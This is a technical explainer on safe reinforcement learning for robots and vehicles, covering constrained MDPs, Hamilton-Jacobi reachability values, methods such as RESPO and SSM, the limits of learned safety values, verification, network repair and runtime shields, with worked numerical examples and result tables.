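Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, as the traditional framework for safe reinforcement learning. It adds a cost and a limit to an ordinary MDP and asks for

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[V_r^\pi(s_0)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[V_c^\pi(s_0)] \le \chi,$$

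where $V_r^\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy $\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ is the same for costs.

Many methods solve this problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward. Training alternates between changing the policy to increase $V_r^\pi - \lambda V_c^\pi$ and adjusting $\lambda$, raising it if the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it if the cost is below.

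For example, suppose a robot can take a fast route with a reward of 10 and three crashes per hundred trips, or a slow route with a reward of 8 and no crashes. The limit is 0.01 crashes per trip. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per crash, the fast route is worth $10 - 0.03\lambda$, which exceeds 8 as long as $\lambda$ is below about 67. Below that value, the robot always takes the fast route and exceeds the crash limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Above it, the robot always takes the slow route, so $\lambda$ falls. The best solution takes the fast route on one trip in three, for an average reward of 8.67. The optimal CMDP policy therefore crashes once in a hundred trips on average, even though the robot could avoid crashes entirely by always taking the slow route.

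Discounting weakens the constraint further. Suppose a policy always crashes at step 500, the crash costs 1 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.99. The discounted cost is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

so this policy satisfies a limit of 0.01. So does every policy whose crash comes at step 459 or later. At ten decisions a second, that is after 46 seconds of driving.

An expected-cost limit implies a bound on the probability of a crash, but the bound is often useless. A crash within $T$ steps contributes at least $\gamma^T$ to the cost, so its probability is at most $\chi / \gamma^T$. In the example, this bound is 152%. To guarantee a crash probability of at most 1% within 500 steps, the limit would have to be about 0.00007.

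A limit of exactly zero removes the problem. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong et al., 2023) shows that $V_c^\pi(s)$ is zero if and only if the policy stays safe from $s$ for all time. This is because costs are never negative, so they cannot cancel out, and discounting shrinks a cost without making it zero. But a zero limit is hard to train with, because the measured cost can never fall below it and so the multiplier $\lambda$ can only rise. In the paper's experiments, a Lagrangian version of PPO with a zero limit had few violations but earned almost no reward.

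### Safety during training

A policy can be safe after training even if the agent crashed thousands of times while learning. In a simulator, these crashes do no harm. Ganai, Gong and colleagues say that limiting violations during training remains an open problem for their method. In Li's experiments on the speed-limit tasks, the agent broke the limit most often early in training, with the cost peaking within the first 100,000 steps and then staying low.

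An agent that learns on a real machine must be kept out of unsafe states from the start of training. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), a quadrotor learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing. A separate controller, computed from a model that treated the quadrotor as a point mass, overrode the learning policy whenever the safety analysis required it. The framework also compared the model with new observations and intervened if confidence in the model fell.

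The guarantee in that experiment applies to the learning policy and the override together. If someone removed the override after training, the learned policy could crash, because it might never have learned to handle the situations in which the override took control.

A clean training record is also weak evidence about the finished policy because nearly all of the recorded runs used earlier weights.

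### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A sum of costs measures how much time an agent spends in danger, and discounting makes late danger count for less. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead records the worst moment of a run. The method takes its name from the partial differential equation that describes it in continuous time. As in the backward calculation for the taxiing aircraft, let $l(s)$ be the signed distance from state $s$ to the unsafe set, positive outside it and zero or negative inside. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the standard definition of the value of a state:

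$$V(s) = \max_\pi\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ l(s_t).$$

A state's safety value is the smallest safety margin during a run that starts there, if the agent follows the policy that makes this minimum as large as possible. If the value is positive, some policy can keep the agent safe forever.

Suppose a vehicle cannot reverse, and each second it can raise or lower its speed by 1 metre per second, then travels at the new speed for that second. If it is 5 metres from an obstacle and moving at 3 metres per second, it can brake at once, travel 2 metres and then 1 metre, and stop 2 metres from the obstacle, so $V = 2$. If it is only 2 metres away at the same speed, $l = 2$, but full braking takes it 1 metre too far, so $V = -1$ and a collision is already inevitable.

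The worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst one later, whichever is smaller. With $s'$ for the state that follows action $a$, this gives the equation

$$V(s) = \min\big(l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big).$$

Classical methods solve the equation for $V$ on a grid of states, which Ganai, Gao and Herbert consider practical for at most about six variables. Reinforcement learning can instead train a neural network to approximate $V$ from recorded steps, but the equation in this form is unsuitable because it has too many solutions. For a vehicle parked 2 metres from an obstacle, the equation becomes $V = \min(2, V)$, which every number up to 2 satisfies, so training would never correct an initial estimate of −5.

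Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a discounted equation:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma \min\big(l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big).$$

For the parked vehicle, the only solution is now $V = 2$. Each update multiplies the difference between any two estimates by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to the same solution from any starting estimate. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which an opponent chooses the most harmful disturbance at each step. Fisac's group applied their equation to a simulated running robot with 18 state variables, three times as many as a grid can usually handle.

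### Some policy or this policy

A positive value means that some policy can keep the agent safe, but verification concerns one particular policy with fixed weights. Suppose the vehicle's policy keeps its speed until it is within 2 metres of the obstacle and then brakes. Starting 5 metres away at 3 metres per second, the vehicle travels 3 metres before it starts braking, so this policy's worst margin is −1, even though the value is 2.

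*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) distinguishes two sets of states. A policy's feasible set contains the states from which that policy stays safe, while the largest feasible set contains those from which at least one policy does. Verifying whether a particular agent can reach an unsafe state requires the first set. The second is still useful because retraining can't make the agent safe from a state outside it.

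To get the value of a fixed policy, one removes the choice of action:

$$V^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma \min\big(l(s),\ V^\pi(s')\big),$$

where $s'$ is now the state that follows the policy's own action. Some training methods use this version for the policy they are currently improving. After training, one would have to estimate it again for the final weights.

If the value were exact and undiscounted, a policy that always moved to the state with the highest value would stay safe when started from any state in the largest feasible set. Trained agents usually don't follow this policy exactly because they also pursue a reward, and their value estimates contain errors.

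### When discounting hides a crash

Fisac's equation has the same weakness as the discounted cost. Suppose a run stays 1 metre from the unsafe set for $n$ steps and then ends up 1 metre inside it, whatever the agent does. Working backwards from the crash, each step replaces $V$ by $(1-\gamma) + \gamma V$, which gives

$$V = 1 - 2\gamma^n.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, this value is positive for every $n$ of 69 or more. A crash that is certain to happen at step 500 gives a value of 0.987, almost the same as a run that stays safe forever. With a factor of 0.999, the sign is right for crashes up to step 692, but only up to step 95 if the margin before the crash is 10 metres instead of 1.

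*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that Fisac's approach inserts the discount ad hoc. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply the margin itself by the discount. They work mainly with the problem of reaching a target, but explain that avoidance is analogous. In discrete steps, the value for avoidance would be

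$$V(s) = \max_\pi\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \gamma^t\, l(s_t).$$

Multiplying a number by $\gamma^t$ never changes its sign, so an inevitable crash gives a negative value however far in the future it is. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their equation also has a single solution and that repeated updates converge to it.

The exact solution therefore distinguishes safe from unsafe states, but a learned approximation may not. A safe run has a value of 0, because its discounted margins shrink towards zero over unlimited time. A run that crashes at step 500 and goes 1 metre into the unsafe region has a value of −0.0066 metres. A network whose error can exceed 7 millimetres can't reliably tell these two runs apart.

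### Reachability estimation with RESPO

In a random environment, a single run no longer determines the value of a state, and averaging the equation over possible next states can mislead. Suppose a state leads to a worst margin of 1 metre with probability 99%, and otherwise to a crash with a margin of −1 metre. The average margin is 0.98 metres, which makes the state look safe despite the 1% chance of a crash.

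RESPO, the 2023 method of Ganai, Gong and colleagues, instead estimates the probability of ever entering the unsafe set, using the one-step equation for Markov chains. It trains a network $p$ to estimate this probability for the safest policy and combines it with the values for reward and cost:

$$\min_\pi \max_\lambda\ \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-p)\big(-V_r^\pi + \lambda V_c^\pi\big) + p\,V_c^\pi\Big].$$

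Where $p$ is near 0, the objective combines the reward with a penalty for each violation, but it reduces to minimising the total cost where $p$ is near 1.

RESPO's predecessor, reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL, 2022), instead minimised the worst future violation from states where violations were unavoidable. If a robot is 5 centimetres inside a forbidden zone, its worst violation is at least 5 centimetres whatever it does, so RCRL's objective does not distinguish between leaving at once and staying 4 centimetres inside forever. RESPO's objective does, because it is based on the total cost of violations. For deterministic environments, Ganai, Gong and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under RESPO's objective returns to the feasible set whenever some policy can, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

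They also prove that training converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy for their problem. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the learning rates are suitable, and that the network can represent a policy that is safe wherever safety is possible. The networks for reward and cost must learn fastest, followed by the policy, then $p$, and finally $\lambda$. The result applies to the limit of endless training and does not specify when a real training run can stop.

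The multiplier also has to be large enough for safety to take priority over reward. The researchers give a formula for a sufficient size:

$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^T\,H_\Delta\,P_{\min}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $H_\Delta$ is the smallest difference between two costs, and $P_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability of reaching a state in the sampled runs. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $H_\Delta = 1$, $P_{\min} = 0.001$, a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the multiplier would have to exceed 2 billion. A smaller multiplier may work in practice, but this argument would not justify it.

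RESPO also discounts its probability estimate, multiplying it by a discount factor at each step back in time so that training converges. With a factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen 500 steps ahead gets an estimated probability of 0.66%.

In simulated tasks with up to 76 observed variables, RESPO generally achieved the best balance between earning reward and avoiding violations. On a task where a robot must press buttons while avoiding moving objects, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. RESPO's violations fell to zero on some tasks but not all.

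Researchers can use "hard constraint" loosely. In another test, two drones had to fly through a tunnel one at a time under two hard constraints: never touch a wall, and stay more than half a metre apart. RESPO's drones never touched a wall, but they kept the required distance only most of the time. The researchers had prioritized avoiding the walls and regarded the result as a success.

### A successor and its remaining violations

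Safe Score Matching (SSM) addresses a limitation in how earlier methods represent a policy. If an obstacle stands straight ahead, steering left and steering right may both be safe while driving forward is not. A policy that draws actions from a bell curve around one preferred action cannot favour both sides without also choosing the middle fairly often. SSM uses a diffusion policy, which starts from a random action and refines it in five steps, so it can learn to go either left or right.

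SSM uses a network trained with Fisac's discounted equation to identify safe states. In those states, it trains the policy towards high-reward actions that the network also classifies as safe. In other states, it trains the policy towards actions with a smaller worst violation. Li and colleagues note that this second rule does not guarantee recovery.

They compared SSM with four other methods on two simulated robots that must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. CAL and ALGD limit the average cost, while RAC is the algorithm from the RCRL work. The cost is the average number of steps above the speed limit per episode, over five training runs:

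| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |
| RAC | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| RESPO | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| SSM | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |

RESPO trained for ten million steps and the others for one million. RAC's high average cost on HalfCheetah comes largely from two of its five training runs, whose policies broke the limit at almost every step. A method that aims to satisfy a state-wise constraint can therefore end up further from satisfying it than a method that limits only the average.

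SSM had the fewest violations on both tasks but did not eliminate them. The 0.0 is rounded, and the spread between training runs was 0.1, so at least one of the five policies still broke the limit. The 0.5 on Swimmer is an average per episode, so the number of episodes with a violation is unknown. Half the episodes could have had one bad step each, or one in a hundred could have had 50.

In another experiment, a simulated quadrotor with nine state variables had to fly to a target and hover there, staying above the ground and within 3 metres of the target. SSM was tested on five-second episodes, one from each of 500 start states outside the unsafe set. With its default settings, it violated the limits in 11 episodes (2.2%), including one crash. These violations were apparently not inevitable from the start states, because another setting had none on the same test set.

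This other setting compared 32 possible actions instead of 8 when estimating the value of a state and left the quadrotor further from its target on average. Its good result may also be partly luck, because the researchers tried a dozen variants on the same 500 start states.

### Why a learned value is no proof

During training, a network learns to make the two sides of the value equation agree. Even if they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, the network's value may be wrong by much more. Let $e$ be its largest error. One update shrinks an error of $e$ to at most $\gamma e$, and the network differs from its own update by at most $\varepsilon$, so $e \le \varepsilon + \gamma e$ and

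$$e \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

A mismatch of 1 centimetre allows an error of 1 metre with a discount factor of 0.99, and 10 metres with a factor of 0.999. Moving the factor closer to 1 reduces the error from discounting but weakens this bound on the learning error. Training measures the mismatch only at sampled states, so the largest $\varepsilon$ is usually unknown.

Li and colleagues show that if the network is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_Q$, requiring an estimated margin of at least $\varepsilon_Q$ ensures that every state that passes has a safe continuation. However, they don't establish such a bound, and their experiments require no extra margin. Even with such a bound, the result would only show that a safe continuation exists, not that the trained policy would take it.

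*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies learned values to cars. It treats the safe set of its discrete-time model as approximately equal to the safe set for continuous motion. That may be good enough for training, but a proof requires every state in the computed set to be safe, and an approximately equal set can contain a few unsafe ones.

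### Checking a learned value

A verifier can treat the learned function as a candidate barrier certificate for a fixed policy, with positive values marking the invariant. The function doesn't need to be an accurate value for this. For the braking vehicle, with distance $d$ and speed $v$, suppose training produced

$$\tilde V(d,v) = d - \tfrac{1}{2}v^2.$$

When the vehicle is 5 metres from the obstacle and moving at 3 metres per second, $\tilde V$ is 0.5, although the true value is 2. If the vehicle always brakes, $\tilde V$ rises by 0.5 every second until the vehicle stops, so $\tilde V$ never becomes negative. Since $d$ is at least as large as $\tilde V$, the vehicle never reaches the obstacle. The check fails for the policy that brakes late, because $\tilde V$ falls to −2.5 after one second.

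This check requires a model of the environment and a network small enough for the verifier to handle. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on synthesising formally verified neural value functions, so researchers are working on combining learning with formal verification.

Without such a model, developers can run the policy from randomly drawn start states that the network classifies as safe. If 3,000 runs produce no violation, the usual bound for clean test runs gives 95% confidence that the policy fails from fewer than 0.1% of such states, but the test doesn't identify which ones.

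Developers may also want to choose how large a margin the network must predict before a state counts as safe. If they test ten margins on the same runs and pick the best, they need to correct for that choice, for example by dividing the permitted 5% error by ten. This raises the bound from about $3/n$ to $5.3/n$ for $n$ clean runs, or from 0.1% to almost 0.18% for 3,000 runs. They can instead choose the margin on one set of runs and test it on another.

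Some guarantees extend to new environments. In work that Ganai, Gao and Herbert review, researchers trained a four-legged robot in simulation, adjusted it in a laboratory and then tested it in real indoor spaces. They used PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a randomised policy's average failure rate in new environments from its performance in the training environments. The new environments must come from the same distribution as the training ones, so a bound derived from offices does not cover a building site.

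A short forward analysis can also compensate for errors in a learned value. The same survey describes a small robot car that checks before each action whether a simple controller could still keep it safe for a fixed number of steps under every permitted disturbance. If not, the car uses a fallback controller. The guarantee covers only those steps and depends on the model and the disturbance bounds.

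The following table compares the main families of methods by what their theory supports. Results in experiments may be better or worse.

| Family | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | During training or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDP with Lagrangian training | Average discounted cost within the limit; unsafe states may remain reachable | Training converges and estimates costs accurately | After |
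| RCRL and RESPO | Convergence to a locally optimal policy for a problem with a state-wise or probabilistic constraint | Endless training, suitable learning rates, a safe policy within the network's range | After |
| SSM | The right training target for each action, but no bound on violations by the finished policy | Exact safety and reward values, deterministic environment | After |
| Exact Hamilton-Jacobi value | The states from which some policy can stay safe | Known model, few variables, no error from discounting | Before or after; concerns no particular trained policy |
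| Learning with an override | No violation while the override is active, possibly only with high probability | Start from a state where the override can keep the agent safe; valid model and disturbance bounds | Both, as long as the override stays in place |
| Learned value checked by a verifier | The fixed policy never reaches an unsafe state | Correct model, sound verifier, unchanged weights | After |
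| Statistical test of the finished policy | Failure rate below a bound, with stated confidence | Independent runs under the conditions of actual use, unchanged weights | After |

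## Acting on a verdict of unsafe or unknown

An "unknown" verdict usually calls for more analysis. After an "unsafe" verdict, engineers have to restrict how people use the agent, change its network, or add a component that can override it.

### When the answer is unknown

The response that takes the least computation is to simulate runs through the region where the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set. For the toy vehicle on a level floor, the one-box analysis raised an alarm at three seconds, when its enclosure covered distances from −0.5 to 6 metres. Simulated runs from the same initial set are all between 2.75 and 3 metres from the obstacle at that time. The enclosure is 26 times as wide as the simulated range, so the alarm probably comes from a loose enclosure rather than from the policy. If a simulated run enters the unsafe set, the verdict changes to "unsafe".

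*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) shows the same pattern for a simulated wheeled robot with a linear steering rule. All the sampled runs pass between two obstacles, but the enclosure touches one of them, so a proof would require a verifier that needs more computation.

A tighter set representation can be enough to remove a false alarm, as zonotopes did for the toy vehicle. The other option is to split the initial set, as branch and bound does for single decisions. Splitting can also give a partial answer. On the sloping floor, the vehicle drifts towards the obstacle by up to 0.1 metres a second. Starts between 8 and 8.2 metres can lead to a collision within 25 seconds, but starts further away cannot. No sound tool can return "safe" for the whole interval from 8 to 10 metres, but one that splits it can prove nine tenths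 of it safe.

If none of this works, engineers can shorten the horizon, as long as they state the new one. On the sloping floor, every start is safe for 24 seconds. The claim must then read "safe for 24 seconds", and the vehicle needs a parking brake to hold it back before the 25th second. Switching off the motor would not help, because the vehicle drifts even when the motor isn't driving it.

### Confirming a counterexample

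A counterexample is a run of the model, so engineers should replay it on the real system, with a block of foam in place of the obstacle. For the toy vehicle, they must reproduce both the start at 8 metres and the drift, for instance on a ramp with the steepest slope the vehicle will meet. If the real vehicle drifts only 2 centimetres a second there, the model's bound on the drift may be too wide. But one run isn't enough evidence to tighten it, because worn tyres or a wet floor could change the result.

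Engineers should also check whether any policy could have avoided the failure from the same start state. If none could, as with the fastest descents in the VerticalCAS benchmark, they should exclude that start state instead of retraining the agent.

Another option is to narrow the operating conditions without changing the network. In the sloping-floor example, one could permit only starts beyond 8.2 metres and runs of at most 25 seconds, or permit only level floors. These conditions must be enforced, for example by a distance check before the start, a timer that applies the brake, or a tilt sensor. Otherwise, the proof depends on every user following the manual.

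### Repairing or retraining the network

Repair changes a trained network just enough to remove its faults. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, developed an early method that uses a verifier to choose the training examples. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, it works as follows:

1. Compute every region of inputs for which the network chooses a forbidden action.
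2. Start a training episode from each corner of these regions. An unsafe action earns a penalty, normally equal to the lowest reward in the earlier training.
3. Update the network with both the new and the old experience, to preserve its performance on the original task.
4. Repeat until no unsafe region remains and the average reward is above a chosen threshold.

The corners are a good choice because the network is linear within each region, so its most extreme outputs occur at the corners. A finite number of points can therefore represent infinitely many unsafe inputs. Computing the regions exactly can take exponential time, so the method first uses a quick over-approximation to discard inputs that are certainly safe. This made the analysis five times as fast and halved its memory use.

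Yang's group applied the method to aircraft collision avoidance networks and a simulated rocket lander, and reported that it repaired every network with negligible loss of performance. The method counts a network as safe if it never chooses a forbidden action in the listed situations, so a series of permitted actions could still crash a repaired lander. The repetition may also never end, because the penalty discourages unsafe actions but doesn't rule them out.

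After a repair, engineers have to check the original safety question again in full. Suppose a repair to the network makes the toy vehicle on the slope stop at 3 metres instead of 2. The vehicle no longer collides in the 25th second, but it still drifts and hits the obstacle in the 35th. Deleting the ReLU unit works better because it produces the reversing vehicle, which stays safe even with much larger drifts.

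Retraining can change the policy more thoroughly, for example with a new reward or a more realistic simulator. The new training runs should include the worst-case drift from the counterexample. Random drift almost never leads to a collision, so the agent would learn almost nothing about the slope from it.

### Training policies that are easier to verify

Some training methods aim for a policy that a verifier can handle easily. One way is to choose a small network, as He and colleagues did so that their tool could bound the robot's actions. Chaudhury and colleagues go further by running the verifier during training. In every training round, they use CROWN's linear bounds to enclose the states that the robot can reach at each step, then adjust the policy to keep these enclosures small, away from obstacles and close to the goal. The training uses no reward from the environment.

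They trained two policies for the wheeled robot with different penalties on the size of the enclosures. The robot behaved almost identically under both, but the enclosures were much tighter for the policy with the larger penalty. A policy can therefore become easier to verify without a visible change in behaviour.

Another penalty applies when the enclosure moves or grows late in the run. In one experiment, the enclosure after 23 steps lay inside the one after 22. The earlier enclosure is therefore an invariant, but it is about five times as long as the goal area.

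These experiments use no reward, so they cannot show how much reward an agent loses when it is made easier to verify. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on both the gain in verifiability and the loss of reward. Its method surrounds each training state with a box of possible measurement errors, computes a range containing every action the policy could choose within that box, and penalises wide ranges. When the range is narrow, a measurement error changes the robot's motion less, so the enclosure of its reachable states grows more slowly from step to step.

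They compared agents by their guaranteed reward, a lower bound that holds for every permitted measurement error. A verifier could handle errors up to nine times as large for agents trained with their method as for agents trained with the other methods. On a navigation task, four tools verified the new agent, while only two verified an agent from standard training. The two navigation controllers in the ARCH competition showed a similar contrast.

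Agents trained against simulated attacks performed better under the attack used in their training, but their guaranteed reward was no higher than with standard training.

When measurement errors are small or absent, the most cautious version can earn less reward than standard training. Its quadrotor, for example, climbs more slowly to its target. Training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as standard training, or four to five times as long for a version that also encloses the estimated returns. Wendl and colleagues stress that the finished agent still needs verification.

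### Shields computed from a finite model

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that could lead to the unsafe set. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced the approach to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They compute the shield from a finite model of the environment and a requirement in temporal logic.

For the simple rule "never enter the unsafe set", the calculation works backwards from a list of the unsafe states. It repeatedly adds any state in which every available action could lead to a state already on the list. When the list stops growing, the shield allows an action only if none of its possible next states is on the list.

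For the braking vehicle that cannot reverse, the list includes the state 2 metres from the obstacle at 3 metres per second, where even full braking is too late to avoid a crash. Keeping the same speed at 5 metres would lead to that state, so the shield forbids it and brakes instead. This prevents the late-braking policy's crash without changing its network.

The calculation needs no information about how the agent learns. Alshiekh's group found that shielding also improved learning in most of their experiments. The main drawback, in their view, is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states.

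In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn the probabilities in this model from data. Their shield limits the probability of a violation and gives each transition a range that probably contains its true probability. Suppose a delivery robot's risk of a collision must be at most 5%. A shortcut led to a crowded hall on 10% of recorded trips, and even the most careful robot has a 20% risk of a collision there. The estimated risk of the shortcut is $0.1 \cdot 0.2 = 2\%$, which is within the limit.

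But with few recorded trips, the true probability of ending up in the hall might be as high as 30%. The risk could then be 6%, so the shield does not let the robot take the shortcut every time. If the alternative route has no risk, the robot may still take the shortcut with probability 5/6, because $\tfrac{5}{6} \cdot 6\% = 5\%$. More data narrows the range of possible probabilities and makes the shield less restrictive.

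They tested the method on variants of three small tasks, including a version of Pacman. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the safety threshold when data were limited, while the robust shields met it. With very little data, it was sometimes impossible to build a robust shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes for each of three training runs, and even 45 episodes without a violation would show only that the failure rate is below 6.4%. The guarantee therefore rests mainly on the proof, which holds with 95% confidence in the learned model.

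### Shields that compute reachable sets during operation

No one can write down a finite model of all traffic situations. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, points out that verification before deployment must cover every permitted state and be repeated after each policy update. A shield that runs during operation needs to find safe actions only for the current state.

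*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) presents such a shield for robots whose equations of motion are unknown. Ten times a second, the agent proposes a plan of several actions. The shield uses recorded motion data to compute an enclosure of the robot's positions and checks whether the enclosure touches an obstacle. If it does, the shield adjusts the actions to move the enclosure clear of the obstacle. Every accepted plan must end with the robot stopped. If the shield finds no safe plan in time, the robot continues with the previous one.

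The safety proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest in a safe place, so staying there is a safe plan. At each later step, it has either a new safe plan or the remainder of the old one.

| Simulated robot | Collisions without shield | Collisions with shield | Reached goal without shield | Reached goal with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot | 48% | 0% | 42% | 57% |
| Quadrotor | 59% | 0% | 54% | 76% |

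The robots reached their goals more often with the shield because a collision ended the run. But the shielded Turtlebot still ran out of time in 43% of runs.

The guarantee assumes that the robot can brake to a halt, detects all obstacles accurately, and moves as it did in the recorded data. The enclosure also depends on an estimate of how sharply the robot's response can change between recorded points. Selim and colleagues found 500 recorded time steps sufficient in their tests but did not prove that they are sufficient. The shield checks positions only every tenth of a second, and the quadrotor can fly almost 80 centimetres in that time.

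*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies reachability analysis to robots controlled by a language model. A shield of this kind does not need to analyse the model's weights.

### What to verify once a shield is in place

The toy vehicle can also avoid a collision on the slope with a shield. Suppose it reverses by 0.2 metres a second whenever $d$ is below 1 metre. With a drift of up to 0.1 metres a second, the interval $[0.9, 10]$ is an invariant:

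- From 2 to 10 metres, the next distance is $0.5d + 1$ minus the drift, which is between 1.9 and 6 metres.
- From 1 to 2 metres, the policy stands still, so the vehicle drifts to 0.9 metres at the closest.
- From 0.9 to 1 metre, reversing outweighs the drift, and the next distance is between 1 and 1.2 metres.

The interval contains the whole initial set and no unsafe distance, so the proof rules out a collision at any time. Starting from 8 metres with the full drift, the vehicle is less than 1 metre away after 15 seconds and then alternates between 0.99 and 1.09 metres.

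This proof still uses the policy's formula for distances above 1 metre. If a retrained policy drove forward 1.5 metres from a distance of 1.2, the vehicle would hit the obstacle before the shield reacted. To make the proof independent of the policy, the shield has to check the proposed move $v$ instead of only the distance. It lets the move through if

$$v \le d - 1,$$

and otherwise reverses by 0.2 metres. A permitted move leaves at least 1 metre before the drift and 0.9 metres after it. Reversing always increases the distance by at least 0.1 metres. From 0.9 metres or more, the vehicle therefore never comes closer than 0.9 metres, whatever its network proposes. With the original policy, this shield intervenes exactly when $d$ is below 1 metre.

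Engineers now have to verify the shield, its model and the backup action in place of the policy:

- The shield must implement the rule correctly and control every command that reaches the motor.
- The model must bound the real drift. The vehicle is safe for drifts of up to 0.2 metres a second, but with more it loses ground even while reversing.
- The backup action must work as assumed. If the vehicle can reverse by only 0.05 metres a second, it still creeps towards the obstacle. The space behind it also has to be free.

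A faulty model may explain one result in Selim and colleagues' comparison. An earlier shield called RTS, also based on reachable sets, had no collisions in three of their tasks but crashed a six-rotor drone in 2% of runs in wind. They do not give the cause, though a model that left out the wind would explain it. Their own shield, which used data recorded in windy conditions, had no collisions.

### How shields fail

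A shield can intervene too often. If the toy vehicle had to reverse below 3 metres instead of 1, it would be just as safe but could never wait at 2 metres, where its policy would otherwise stop. Loose enclosures and wide disturbance bounds have the same effect, because they make the shield block actions that only seem dangerous. Krasowski warns that with a poorly chosen specification, the only provably safe action may be a trivial one, such as standing still at a junction. In one of Selim's tasks, where the highest rewards lay next to the unsafe set, the shielded robot moved 12% more slowly than the unshielded one, which collided in 11.4% of runs.

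A shield has to keep the agent out of states where no safe action is left. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield always permits at least one action, but the proof holds only within the model. If someone puts the toy vehicle down with a wall 10 centimetres behind it, reversing is no longer safe. Two shields can also conflict, as when one requires the vehicle to reverse from an obstacle and the other requires it to move forward, away from a person behind it. Engineers therefore have to compute one shield for both requirements.

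Some agents have no general backup action. A ground robot can usually stop, and Selim and colleagues suggest that an aircraft can circle. But for an agent that treats sepsis, withholding treatment is itself a hazard, so a shield would need a safe dose for each condition the patient could be in.

Delays weaken the guarantee because the state changes while the shield is reading and computing. If the shield for the original toy policy uses distances that are $k$ seconds old, it reacts $k$ seconds late, and the vehicle can get as close as

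$$0.9 - 0.1k$$

metres. It tolerates a delay of eight seconds but not nine. A car at 30 metres per second has far less time, since it travels 3 metres in a tenth of a second. The remedy is to enclose all states that the agent could have reached since the last reading, and to check the action from each of them. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) cites research on shields for delayed observations. For slow calculations, Selim's fallback to the previous plan is a solution. On the drone in wind, the calculation took 72 of the available 100 milliseconds on average and varied widely, so this fallback was probably needed at times.

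Finally, a policy may learn to depend on its shield. Suppose the toy vehicle earns more reward for getting close to the obstacle quickly, and the shield silently replaces every dangerous move. A reckless proposal and a cautious one then lead to the same motion and reward, so training does not favor the cautious one. If the shield fails or someone removes it, the vehicle crashes.

Selim and colleagues counter this by penalising the agent whenever it proposes an unsafe plan. Developers can check how much the policy still depends on the shield by running it without the shield in simulation and counting the collisions. They can also record how often the shield intervenes in normal use. If it intervenes more often with the same policy, the surroundings may no longer match the model.
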